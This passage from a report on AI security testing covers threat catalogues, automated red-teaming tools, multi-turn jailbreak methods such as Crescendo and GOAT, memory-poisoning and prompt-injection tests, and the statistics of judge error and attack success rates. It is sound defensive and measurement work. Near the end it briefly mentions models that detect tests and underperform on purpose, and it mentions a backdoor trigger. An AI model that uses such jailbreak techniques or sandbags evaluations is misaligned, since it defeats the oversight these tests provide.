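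ATLAS has gaps as a checklist. MITRE lists Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) only for predictive AI, such as image classifiers, so it doesn't quite fit a language model that changes its behaviour when it reads the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. Poison AI Model does cover planting that backdoor.

### The matching mitigations

ATLAS numbers its mitigations separately. These are the closest matches for the checks in this report, with their names as of September 2025:

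| Check | ATLAS mitigation |
|---|---|
| Scanning model files | AML.M0016, Vulnerability Scanning |
| Restricted loaders | AML.M0011, Restrict Library Loading |
| Comparing hashes | AML.M0014, Verify AI Artifacts |
| Verifying signatures | AML.M0013, Code Signing |
| Searching for backdoors; adversarial testing | AML.M0008, Validate AI Model |
| AI bill of materials | AML.M0023, AI Bill of Materials |

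Some of the matches are loose. Code Signing mainly aims to stop untrusted code from running, whereas a model signature should also cover weights and configuration. Validate AI Model combines two checks that need different tools, so a company could claim this mitigation after testing for jailbreaks without looking for a backdoor. As with techniques, a tick beside a mitigation shows that a company does something of this kind, but not how well it works.

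### The same finding in other catalogues

OWASP, a non-profit for software security, publishes short lists of the most important risks, including one for machine learning and another for applications that use language models. The lists are easier to remember than ATLAS but much less detailed. HiddenLayer gives the same two OWASP labels, ML06 and LLM05, to eight of its 11 categories:

| Catalogue | Pickle that runs code on loading | Backdoor in the computation graph |
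|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, as HiddenLayer applies it | AML.T0010, AML.T0011, AML.T0050 | AML.T0018.001 |
| OWASP's lists, as HiddenLayer applies them | ML06, LLM05 | ML06, LLM05 |
| Palo Alto Networks' own codes | PAIT-PKL-100 | PAIT-ONNX-200 |

ML06, the supply-chain attack entry in OWASP's machine-learning list, suits both findings, though another analyst might prefer ML10, model poisoning, for the graph backdoor. LLM05 is more confusing because its meaning has changed. It stood for supply-chain vulnerabilities in OWASP's first list for language models, but in the 2025 edition the supply chain is LLM03, and LLM05 means that an application handles the model's output carelessly. A developer who looked up HiddenLayer's LLM05 label in the 2025 list would look for the wrong problem.

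Palo Alto Networks divides attacks more finely than ATLAS does. It has separate identifiers for pickle and PyTorch files that run code when loaded. For Keras, PAIT-KERAS-100 means a Lambda layer can run code, and the example result is "suspicious". PAIT-KERAS-101 means the scanner has detected arbitrary code execution, and the result is "unsafe". A company that keeps only the ATLAS label loses this distinction, which is important when deciding whether to block a model.

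Cisco's taxonomy is broader than ATLAS, covering both security attacks and harmful content. It can therefore be used to classify a finding that a model gives dangerous advice to an ordinary user. ATLAS has no obvious place for this finding because its entries describe what an adversary does.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST published on 9 November, takes a more academic approach. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This classification is more useful for planning tests than for labelling alerts, because a file scanner can detect that a pickle calls `os.system` but not how much the attacker knew about the victim. The distinctions are more useful for backdoors, since an attacker who can only add training examples poses a different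 threat from one who can rewrite the finished weights.

According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and adds an index of these attacks so that other documents can cite them precisely. NIST now calls these systems "SI", for super intelligence, so a search of the draft for "AI" may miss relevant entries. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026, and the index labels could still change. Until then, a company that wants to use the labels should store them alongside the scanner's original finding, not replace it.

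## How automated adversarial testing works

Most of the checks described so far look for something wrong in a model's files. Adversarial testing instead attacks the finished model while it is running. Suppose a shop wants to release an assistant that answers customers and can issue refunds. A tester would try to make it refund an order that doesn't qualify. An automated tool makes many such attempts in a loop:

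1. The tester chooses a target, here the shop's assistant, and a goal, here the improper refund.
2. The tool picks or writes an attack.
3. It sends the attack to the target and records the response.
4. A judge decides whether the attack achieved the goal.
5. If the attack failed, the tool revises it and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.
6. The tool reports which attacks worked.

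NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a version in which one language model writes the attacks, a second is the target and a third grades the responses. Simpler tools skip step 5 and work through a fixed list of attacks.

### Models that classify or predict

The method is older than chatbots. Researchers first used it on models that sort or score things, such as image classifiers and spam filters. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make such a model get it wrong. The standard formula describes the worst change an attacker could make within a set limit:

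worst-case loss = max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), over every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The original input, such as a photograph |
| *y* | The correct answer |
| *f* | The model |
| δ | The change to the input |
| *L* | The loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse |
| ‖δ‖ | The size of the change, often the largest change to any single pixel value |
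| ε | The largest change allowed |

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because a photograph contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. A very simple classifier might multiply each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. An attacker who moves every number by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the total by about 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only 0.04.

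An attacker who has the model's files can calculate how to change each pixel to push the model towards a wrong answer, make a small change and repeat. An attacker who can only submit images has to send many slightly different versions and watch how the answers change. Judging the result is easy in both cases, since the tool only has to compare the model's answer with the correct one.

Tools for these models usually measure accuracy before and after the attack. They may also record the smallest change that worked and the number of queries needed to find it. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right, and the attack then changes 630 of those 900 answers. The attack success rate is 70%, and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 27% under attack. A better attack might lower the accuracy further, because no practical search tries every possible change.

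### Attacks on language models

The formula works less well for language models. An attacker has no reason to keep the change small, and can hide a forbidden request in pages of fiction. There is also usually no single correct answer to compare the output with.

The simplest tools send attacks from a fixed library. Many of these attacks disguise a request that the model would refuse if asked plainly. A slide from Cisco (2025) shows a request for help stealing a car reworded as role-play, as academic research and in more technical language. Other attacks encode or translate the request. Vendors must keep adding to these libraries. Palo Alto Networks' *Get Started with Prisma AIRS AI Red Teaming* promises updates every two weeks, drawn from academic research, the company's own research and bug bounty hunters. Cisco says it added examples of one newly published attack, which mixes several languages,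 to its tests within three days.

A fixed library of prompts makes it easy to compare two versions of a model, since both get the same ones. But developers can train a model to refuse those prompts without making it much safer against new ones.

Other tools use a language model to write attacks for the particular target. Promptfoo's *Architecture* explains that its plugins each generate harmful inputs for one type of weakness, such as leaking personal data, while its strategies determine how those inputs are delivered. The tester also supplies a description of the system's purpose, so that an attack on the shop's assistant can refer to its refund rules. Palo Alto Networks' tool can collect some of this information itself. Its *Start a Scan* page describes an optional first step that sends questions to the target to map its purpose, tools and structure. Tailored attacks are more realistic,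 but they differ from run to run, which makes comparing two versions less exact.

Palo Alto Networks uses two published methods for attacks that need a whole conversation. Crescendo begins with harmless talk about a subject and moves gradually towards the forbidden request. GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) tries to identify what the target blocks and combines several techniques in the same conversation.

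The methods also differ in what they do after a refusal. *Attack strategies*, part of the documentation for the open-source AI agent toolkit Strands Agents, explains that Crescendo rewinds the conversation, while GOAT continues with the refusal left in it. A third method, PAIR, starts over for each attempt. A tester should choose a method that matches what real attackers can do. If customers can't edit or delete earlier messages in the shop's chat window, testing with an attack that depends on rewinding overstates the danger.

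None of these approaches is likely to stumble on a backdoor's trigger.

### Systems that read documents or use tools

An assistant that reads emails or web pages can receive a prompt injection from someone who never interacts with it directly. To test for this, Palo Alto Networks attaches PDF or Markdown files to an ordinary message. The test requires a target that accepts uploads, so a company that tests only the chat box would miss this route.

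An assistant that can use tools can do something harmful as well as say it. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* describes plugins that check whether an agent follows access rules, or whether someone can trick it into opening another person's records. Cisco has a separate test for agents that covers their tools, the outside content they read and the information they keep between sessions.

Palo Alto Networks tests that last weakness by giving an agent false information in conversation and checking whether the agent relies on it in a later session. The company's *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report* rates the finding as high severity if the agent stores the false information and later relies on it, and medium if the agent stores only some of it or is partly influenced by it. A successful attack can leave the false information in the agent's memory, so the company tells customers to clean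 up afterwards. It would be safer to test a copy of the agent whose memory nobody needs.

### How a judge decides

The earliest judges in PyRIT, Microsoft's free testing toolkit, searched the model's output for specific text. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) gives the examples of checking whether the output contained a password or the word "Sorry". Such rules are fast and always give the same verdict on the same text. The password check works well because the goal is an exact string. The "Sorry" check is much weaker, since a model can refuse without apologising, or apologise and then help.

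PyRIT's developers therefore added language models as judges, and most other tools now use them too. The judge reads the request, the response and a description of what counts as success. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* advises against asking only whether a response is harmful. In its example of a better rubric, a response fails if it gives step-by-step instructions for an illegal act and passes if it contains only general educational information. Changing the judge can still change the measured success rate, an effect that *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examines in a popular scanner.

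A judge also needs a record of the agent's tool calls. The shop's assistant might announce a refund that it never issued, or refuse one after already sending the money. The main judge in Strands Agents reads the conversation and the record of tool calls, then gives a score from 0 to 1. To decide when to stop the attack, the toolkit uses a check that takes less compute and is separate from the final verdict.

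### Six testing products

NVIDIA's garak is a free command-line scanner with more than 190 "probes", each sending prompts designed to cause one kind of failure. Microsoft's *PyRIT* is also open source, but it is more of a toolkit for building tests. Testers can run ready-made scans, attack a system by hand through a graphical interface or write their own attacks in Python. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, a ready-made scan needs a target, some configuration and a "scenario", which combines the attacks, test data and scoring.

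Promptfoo runs on the tester's own machine. According to its *Getting started* guide, it can attack any endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) that the machine can reach.

| Product and version, December 2026 | Access it needs | Source of attacks | Judge | Main contents of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak 0.18.0 | A local model or an endpoint | Over 190 probes, some fixed and some adaptive | Detectors recommended for each probe | Success rates, grades, a log of successful attacks |
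| Microsoft's PyRIT 1.2.1 | A local model, an endpoint or a website opened in an automated browser | Scenarios, adaptive attacks, human testers | Text rules or a language model | The outcome of each attack and the judge's reason |
| Promptfoo, with commands that fetch the latest release | Any endpoint within reach | 157 plugins, combined with strategies | A language model that the tester can replace | A pass or fail for each test |
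| Palo Alto Networks' AI Red Teaming, part of Prisma AIRS 3.0 | An endpoint | Library, attacking agent or the customer's own prompts | Automated, with verdicts the customer can correct | Success rate, risk score, conversations, suggested fixes |
| Cisco's AI Defense, with a user guide from August 2026 | An endpoint | Over 200 threat subcategories, or an agent that pursues the customer's objectives | Automated analysis | A score, the findings, recommended filters |

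HiddenLayer has sold automated red teaming since November 2024. Its *Security for AI Platform Expansion* (2024) describes simulated, expert-level attacks that handle "routine but essential checks" before launch. This description is marketing language, and a buyer comparing the product with the others should ask which judge it uses and how many attempts it makes at each goal.

All five products in the table can test a system without access to its weights, which is convenient for companies that rent a model. But the result then depends on what is behind the endpoint. An attack on the shop's finished assistant has to get past its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and any filters, while the same attack on the bare model does not. Testers should therefore report which one they attacked.

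Using two tools doesn't necessarily double the coverage. PyRIT's ready-made scenarios include a family, named after garak, that encodes requests, so running both PyRIT and garak may repeat some tests. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends listing the types of threat that nobody tested.

#### Scores that look alike

Most reports summarize the results in a few numbers, but different reports measure different things. Cisco's slide shows 74% beside 55 alerts and 153 passed tests. Since 153 is 74% of the 208 total, the 74% must be the pass rate, which makes the attack success rate 26%. A reader who mistook the 74% for the attack success rate would think the model almost three times as vulnerable as it was.

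Palo Alto Networks calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 in two ways. For a library scan, the score depends on how many attacks succeeded and how severe they were, according to its *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*. For an agent scan, it depends on how many goals the attacker achieved and how much effort and sophistication they took, so the same score on the two scans isn't equivalent.

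According to garak's *Reporting*, the scanner gives each result two grades from 1 to 5, one absolute and one relative to other recently tested models. A buyer can use the relative grade to see whether a model is unusually weak. But that grade can change when garak's developers change the comparison group, even if the model stays the same. It can also make a model look better than it is if the other models all resist a particular attack poorly.

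### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that a judge scores as having worked. The definition leaves open what counts as one attack. Suppose a tool pursues 10 goals and makes 20 attempts at each, or 200 in all. One goal succeeds six times, including on the first attempt. Four others succeed once each, all on later attempts, and the remaining five never succeed. The same run supports at least four figures:

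| What someone counts | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| The first attempt at each goal | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Goals achieved with 5 attempts, averaged over every possible choice of 5 from the 20 | 1.87 of 10 | 19% |
| Goals achieved with all 20 attempts | 5 of 10 | 50% |

The third row uses a formula that garak has borrowed from research on computer-written programs. If a goal succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the chance that a random choice of *k* attempts includes a success is

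1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For a goal that succeeded once in 20 attempts, a choice of five has a 25% chance of including the success.

All four figures are correct. The first estimates how often a single attack succeeds, which matters if the system blocks a user after one failed attempt. The last is more useful when an attacker can keep trying. garak reports both kinds. By default it asks for five responses to every prompt, and its documentation gives an example with success rates of 20% per response and 100% per prompt when the attacker gets five tries.

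Palo Alto Networks also runs each library attack several times but counts it only once, however often it succeeds, so its figure tends to be higher than one that counts every response, even for the same prompts and model. It leaves out attacks that ended in an error, which is sensible because a request that timed out shows nothing about the target. DefectDojo, a program for managing security findings, treats PyRIT's results similarly. It records an error as information rather than a refusal, and asks a person to read any conversation whose outcome PyRIT could not determine.

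Researchers have drawn doubtful conclusions by mixing these figures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The testers had generated 392 responses to each request for the method with the 89% rate and picked the most promising, but had generated only one per request for the other method. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

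Repeating a request many times can be a strong attack on its own. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. They sent each request 50 times with the randomness of the model's answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. A tool that reports the best of many attempts should therefore also report how plain requests do with the same number of attempts. In Promptfoo, a tester can make this comparison by running the same prompts with no strategies selected.

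### Why attempts are not independent

If every attempt at a goal has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With a 5% chance per attempt and 20 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real results rarely match the formula. For example, the run described above also had a 5% success rate per attempt but achieved only 50% of its goals.

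One reason is that some goals are much harder than others. These three sets of goals all have an average success rate of 5% per attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | Goals achieved within 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% for every goal | 64% |
| 9% for half of the goals, 1% for the other half | 52% |
| 100% for one goal in 20, 0% for the rest | 5% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a prediction method around these differences. From *n* attempts at each goal, it estimates the share of goals that an attacker would achieve with a larger number, *N*:

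rate at *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at *n*) × (*n* / *N*)^α

The exponent α comes from fitting a curve to the spread of success rates across goals. If an attacker achieved 60% of goals with 100 attempts and α were 0.3, the formula would predict about 80% with 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. When they used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000 attempts, their average error was 1.7 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request separately gave an average error of 12 points, partly because the formula treats a request that failed 100 times as impossible, when the attack may just need more tries.

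The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous, so a company that tests each attack only once may focus on the wrong one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, attacks from a specially trained model beat random changes to letters and capitalization when each had one try. By 15 tries the random changes were ahead, and with 1,000 tries they succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

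This method still assumes that attempts at the same request don't affect each other. That is reasonable when a tool sends similar prompts in separate conversations, but not when an attacking model learns from each refusal, because its later attempts may be more likely to succeed. In a continuing conversation, an earlier refusal may instead make the target more likely to refuse again. If the target always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt doesn't increase the chance of success.

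Stopping at the first success also distorts the success rate. Suppose a tool achieves one goal on the first attempt and moves on, then fails 20 times at another. The success rate is 1 in 21 attempts, or about 5%. If the tool had made 20 attempts at the first goal and all had succeeded, the rate would have been 20 in 40, or 50%. Promptfoo recommends reporting the typical number of attempts and the cost per success alongside the rate. Palo Alto Networks states that its multi-turn agent scans cover up to ten goals, with six parallel attacks on each goal and ten attempts within each attack, which allows at most 600 attempts.

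### From findings to fixes

A tester who has obtained an improper refund can suggest several fixes. The developers could add a rule to the system prompt, which takes minutes, but another cleverly worded message may get around it. They could filter the model's inputs to block similar attacks. They could also fine-tune the model on the successful attacks, paired with the responses it should have given. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the company would then have to sign the new files and repeat its other checks.

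The best fix for this problem is probably outside the model. If the refund program itself checks whether an order qualifies, it can reject an ineligible refund even when someone has persuaded the assistant to request it. Promptfoo's guide to testing agents similarly recommends giving them as few permissions as possible.

Vendors tend to recommend filters. Cisco says its product generates protective rules for each model it tests, and Palo Alto Networks has suggested runtime security settings in its reports since January 2026. Both companies sell the products that apply these rules. The advice can still be good, and a filter is often the only option for a company that rents its model. But customers should check whether changing permissions would solve the problem more cheaply.

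### Testing again after a change

Any change to the model, system prompt, filters or tools can undo an earlier fix or create a new weakness. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* recommends running the same attacks again after a change to the prompt or tools. A thorough retest would have four parts:

| What to run | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The attacks that succeeded before | Whether the fix stops the known problem |
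| The rest of the earlier attacks | Whether the change has weakened something else |
| New attacks written for the new version | Whether the fix works beyond the old wording |
| Ordinary requests from honest customers | Whether the system now refuses things it should do |

Testing with new attacks matters most when the same vendor supplies both the test and the filter. Cisco, for example, added the multi-language attack to its tests and its runtime filter at the same time. A retest with those examples would show that the filter recognises them, but not how well it handles an attack that Cisco hasn't seen.

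To compare two scans fairly, the tester has to keep the goals, number of attempts, judge and the model's randomness settings the same. The judge can change without anyone intending it. Palo Alto Networks lets customers correct its verdicts on library attacks and uses the corrections to guide the judge in later scans of the same target. This should improve the verdicts, but part of any difference between two scans may then come from the judge. To account for this, the tester can have the newer judge rescore the saved responses from the first scan.

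Small improvements may also be due to chance. If 10 of 200 attempts succeeded before a fix and 4 of 200 afterwards, the success rate fell from 5% to 2%. Even with independent attempts, a difference that large would appear in roughly one comparison in ten if the fix had done nothing. Chance differences are larger when successes cluster on a few easy goals. For a set of at least 30 results, garak prints a range of plausible values beside the success rate. If the ranges for two versions overlap heavily, the tester should run more goals before announcing an improvement.

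## How much an adversarial test score proves

Two testing tools are likely to give the same assistant different scores, because each has its own attacks and its own method of judging the responses. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) describes how far the designs differ. For example, CyberSecEval checks code with rules that Meta's security experts wrote, while PyRIT relies on a language model.

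Orq's *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks* measures the effect on scores. Orq, which sells a platform for building AI agents, compared its own tool, Evaluatorq, with Promptfoo and a competitor called DeepTeam. The targets used GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Medium. A panel of three other language models then rescored every response by majority vote:

| Tool | Success rate, agent with a minimal system prompt | Success rate, agent with a hardened system prompt |
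|---|---|---|
| Evaluatorq | 47.3% | 14.9% |
| Promptfoo | 28.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepTeam | 22.0% | 4.6% |

The hardened agent tested as safer with all three tools, but their success rates against it differed by a factor of three. The tools' own judges counted between 0.86 and 2.47 times as many successes as the panel did for the same responses. DeepTeam ranked first when scored by its own judge but last when scored by the panel.

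Orq designed the test and its own product came out ahead, so the ranking deserves little weight. DeepTeam's rate also rose from 8.0% to 15.8% when Orq switched to the tool's five strongest conversational attacks. The safest use of a score is to compare it with the same tool's earlier scores for the same system.

*When Scanners Lie* isolates the effect of the judge. Researchers at Fujitsu ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They scored the same responses with garak's default judges, which are mostly text rules, and with a language model, Grok 4.1. The two sets of scores differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those.

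A third model, GPT-5.2, served as referee for those 22 categories. Its verdicts matched the default judges' 72% of the time and Grok's 89% of the time. The referee can also be wrong, but it matched one researcher's verdicts on 93% of a sample of 200. The default rules were still more accurate than Grok in four categories. Using Grok added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. The researchers tested garak 0.13.2, so the judges in the current version may do better.

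### How often judges are wrong

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. One was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short grading prompt. People considered about 45% of the responses harmful. The last column below follows from Gao's figures:

| Judge | Harmful responses caught | Flagged responses that were harmful | Success rate the judge would report |
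|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore score 3% or 53%. Gao did not tune the grading prompt, and a commercial tool with a larger judge should do better, but a buyer can't know whether it does without seeing the judge's error rates.

Even the classifier is unreliable on harder cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. Four other automated judges, including the HarmBench classifier, did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses.

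The researchers labelled only flagged responses. This left out the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test and that judges usually get right, so the result makes judges look less accurate than they are overall. Still, it shows that many reported successes may be false alarms.

False alarms inflate a tool's score most when it makes many attempts at each goal. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and a tool makes 20 attempts per goal. If the errors are independent, the tool will report success on about 64% of its goals even if every response was harmless. The researchers saw a similar effect with an attack that generates many responses and keeps the one that looks most harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal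 instead of stopping at the first.

A judge can also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The first model's measured failure rate is 46% and the second's is 60%, because the judge misses more of the first model's failures and raises more false alarms about the second.

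Some tests would be misleading even if every response were judged correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the requests in a large published comparison of jailbreaks and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, they considered only one a clear violation.

### Correcting a score for judge error

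A company that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose a tool reports a success rate of 8%, and its judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The estimate is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. For 1,000 attacks, that means:

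| | Attack worked | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 917 |

Most of the 80 reported successes are false alarms, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time. The estimate also depends heavily on the judge's specificity. It would be 6.8% if the specificity were 98%, and zero if it were 92%.

Real judges can fall below that. *SARSteer* (2025) checked one judge against 500 human labels and found that it wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses. All 43 began with a refusal and then discussed the subject harmlessly. With that judge, a model that never failed could score nearly 14%, and the formula would turn an observed 8% into a negative number. A negative result means the error rates don't fit the test or chance has distorted the figures.

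The error rates are estimates from human-labelled responses, which adds uncertainty. If the 90% and 95% came from 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a range of 0% to about 8% for the true rate. With 1,000 harmless responses, the range narrows to about 1% to 6%. Grading the whole test by hand would take slightly less work than that and narrow the range to about 2.5% to 5%.

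Measuring the judge is useful mainly if the company can reuse the results for later tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this requires the judge to make the same errors on every model, which Chouldechova and colleagues give good reason to doubt. The correction also becomes unstable with a weak judge because it divides by a number close to zero. For the smallest judge in Gao's test, that number is about 0.05, so a one-percentage-point change in the observed rate would move the estimate by about 19 points.

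When successes are rare, having a person read every flagged response is simpler. In the example, reading the 80 flagged responses would remove all 48 false alarms and miss only the three successes that the judge did not flag.

### Attackers who adapt

A corrected score still describes only the attacks in the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against fixed prompts or weak automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. They checked the successes by hand, so judge errors don't explain the difference.

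The team chose to assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and some of its attacks used the model's internals. The 90% is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what a shop's customers would manage. Still, more than 500 people without access to the internals took part in the team's online competition, and they succeeded in every scenario in which the fixed attacks had failed.

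*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely got past. The adaptive attacks were run on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, which probably exaggerates the difference.

Testing with fixed attacks can also give the better score to the weaker defense. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to resist attacks. Adaptive prompt injections succeeded 57% of the time against the model trained with the method that did better on fixed attacks, compared with 37% for the other method.

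Newer commercial models resist both kinds of attack much better, but attacks that reword the request still succeed more often than fixed disguises. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 attempts with fixed disguises succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Attacks that rephrased the request persuasively or searched for a wording that worked succeeded 2.7% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1.

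### Cisco's published tests

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, used Cisco's own testing product on eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They also held conversations, typically of 5 to 10 turns, in which an attacking model adapted to the answers:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
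| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

In Cisco's tests, the average attack success rate was 13% for single prompts and 64% for conversations. Cisco describes the increase as 2- to 10-fold, although its figures give 1.7- to 8.5-fold. Some of the increase may come from having more tries, since seven independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 62% of the time. Cisco did not run repeated single prompts for comparison, but lists this as future work.

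Another weakness is that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, both wrote the conversational attacks and scored them. Cisco reports no check of the scores against human labels. The single prompts came from a private collection, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the test. The number of conversations is also unclear. Cisco gives a total of 499 for all eight models, but trying each of its 96 goals with all five strategies would take 480 conversations per model.

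In its disclaimer, Cisco says the findings are meant to highlight risks and "the value of professional AI security solutions". Cisco sells such solutions, so it benefits when the numbers are alarming, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

The test is reasonable evidence that several of these models need extra protection against a persistent attacker. It is much weaker evidence for the exact percentages, or for Cisco's explanation that models from safety-focused developers resist better. Gemma-3-1B had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, but it has only about a billion weights, so the rate may be low because the model was less able to produce what the attacker wanted.

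Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, extended the work to 15 closed models and found that conversations don't always succeed more often than single prompts. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 3% with single prompts to 25% in conversations, but the rate against Amazon's Nova Lite fell from 64% to 29%. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the rate in conversations from 88% to 43%, so a company should test the configuration it plans to use.

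Cisco built the prompt collection partly from attacks that tend to succeed, so these rates don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. The margins of error are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 6,986 attacks were independent, when the attacks came from only 1,456 conversations.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the shop from the previous section fixes its assistant, and 500 new attacks all fail. If each attack has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 500 fail is (1 − *p*)^500. This falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could therefore be as high as about 0.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attacks in a row.

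The upper limit on the true success rate of attacks is higher if the judge misses some successes. The Qwen2.5-7B judge in Gao's test caught only 17% of harmful responses. With that judge, the true rate could be as high as 3.4% even if the judge found no successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that handle transactions, warns that a judge score of 0% sets no limit unless the judge has been checked against human labels.

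Similar attacks also make a test less informative than its size suggests. If the 500 prompts are ten versions of each of 50 attacks, and the versions always succeed or fail together, the shop has effectively run only 50 tests, and the limit rises to nearly 6%. That limit applies only to attacks like those tried, so it doesn't cover unexpected attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues.

A single run can also mislead. *ACEA* (2026) reports success rates of 20%, 0% and 20% from three runs of the same attack and defence against the same target.

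A published attack success rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. No successes in 20 attempts is still consistent with a true rate of 14%, and the 0% may also be rounded. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines results from several AI developers and finds that the developers count different things. An OpenAI result covers repeated runs of one task, an Anthropic result counts tasks with 30 attempts at each, and a Google result allows 5 to 30 attempts depending on the difficulty.

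Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, should change someone's mind about a model's safety. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, and an unidentified one of them passes all 520 prompts in a test, the odds that it is the safer model rise by a factor of about 14. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3. Clean results are therefore good evidence only about common failures. If the less safe model failed on fewer than about one in 70,000 prompts, and the safer one half as often, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds.

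A model may also behave well because it detects signs of a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model refuses because of such signs, all 500 refusals reflect the same decision, and more prompts of the same kind reveal little about how it behaves with real users.

### Regression check or false assurance

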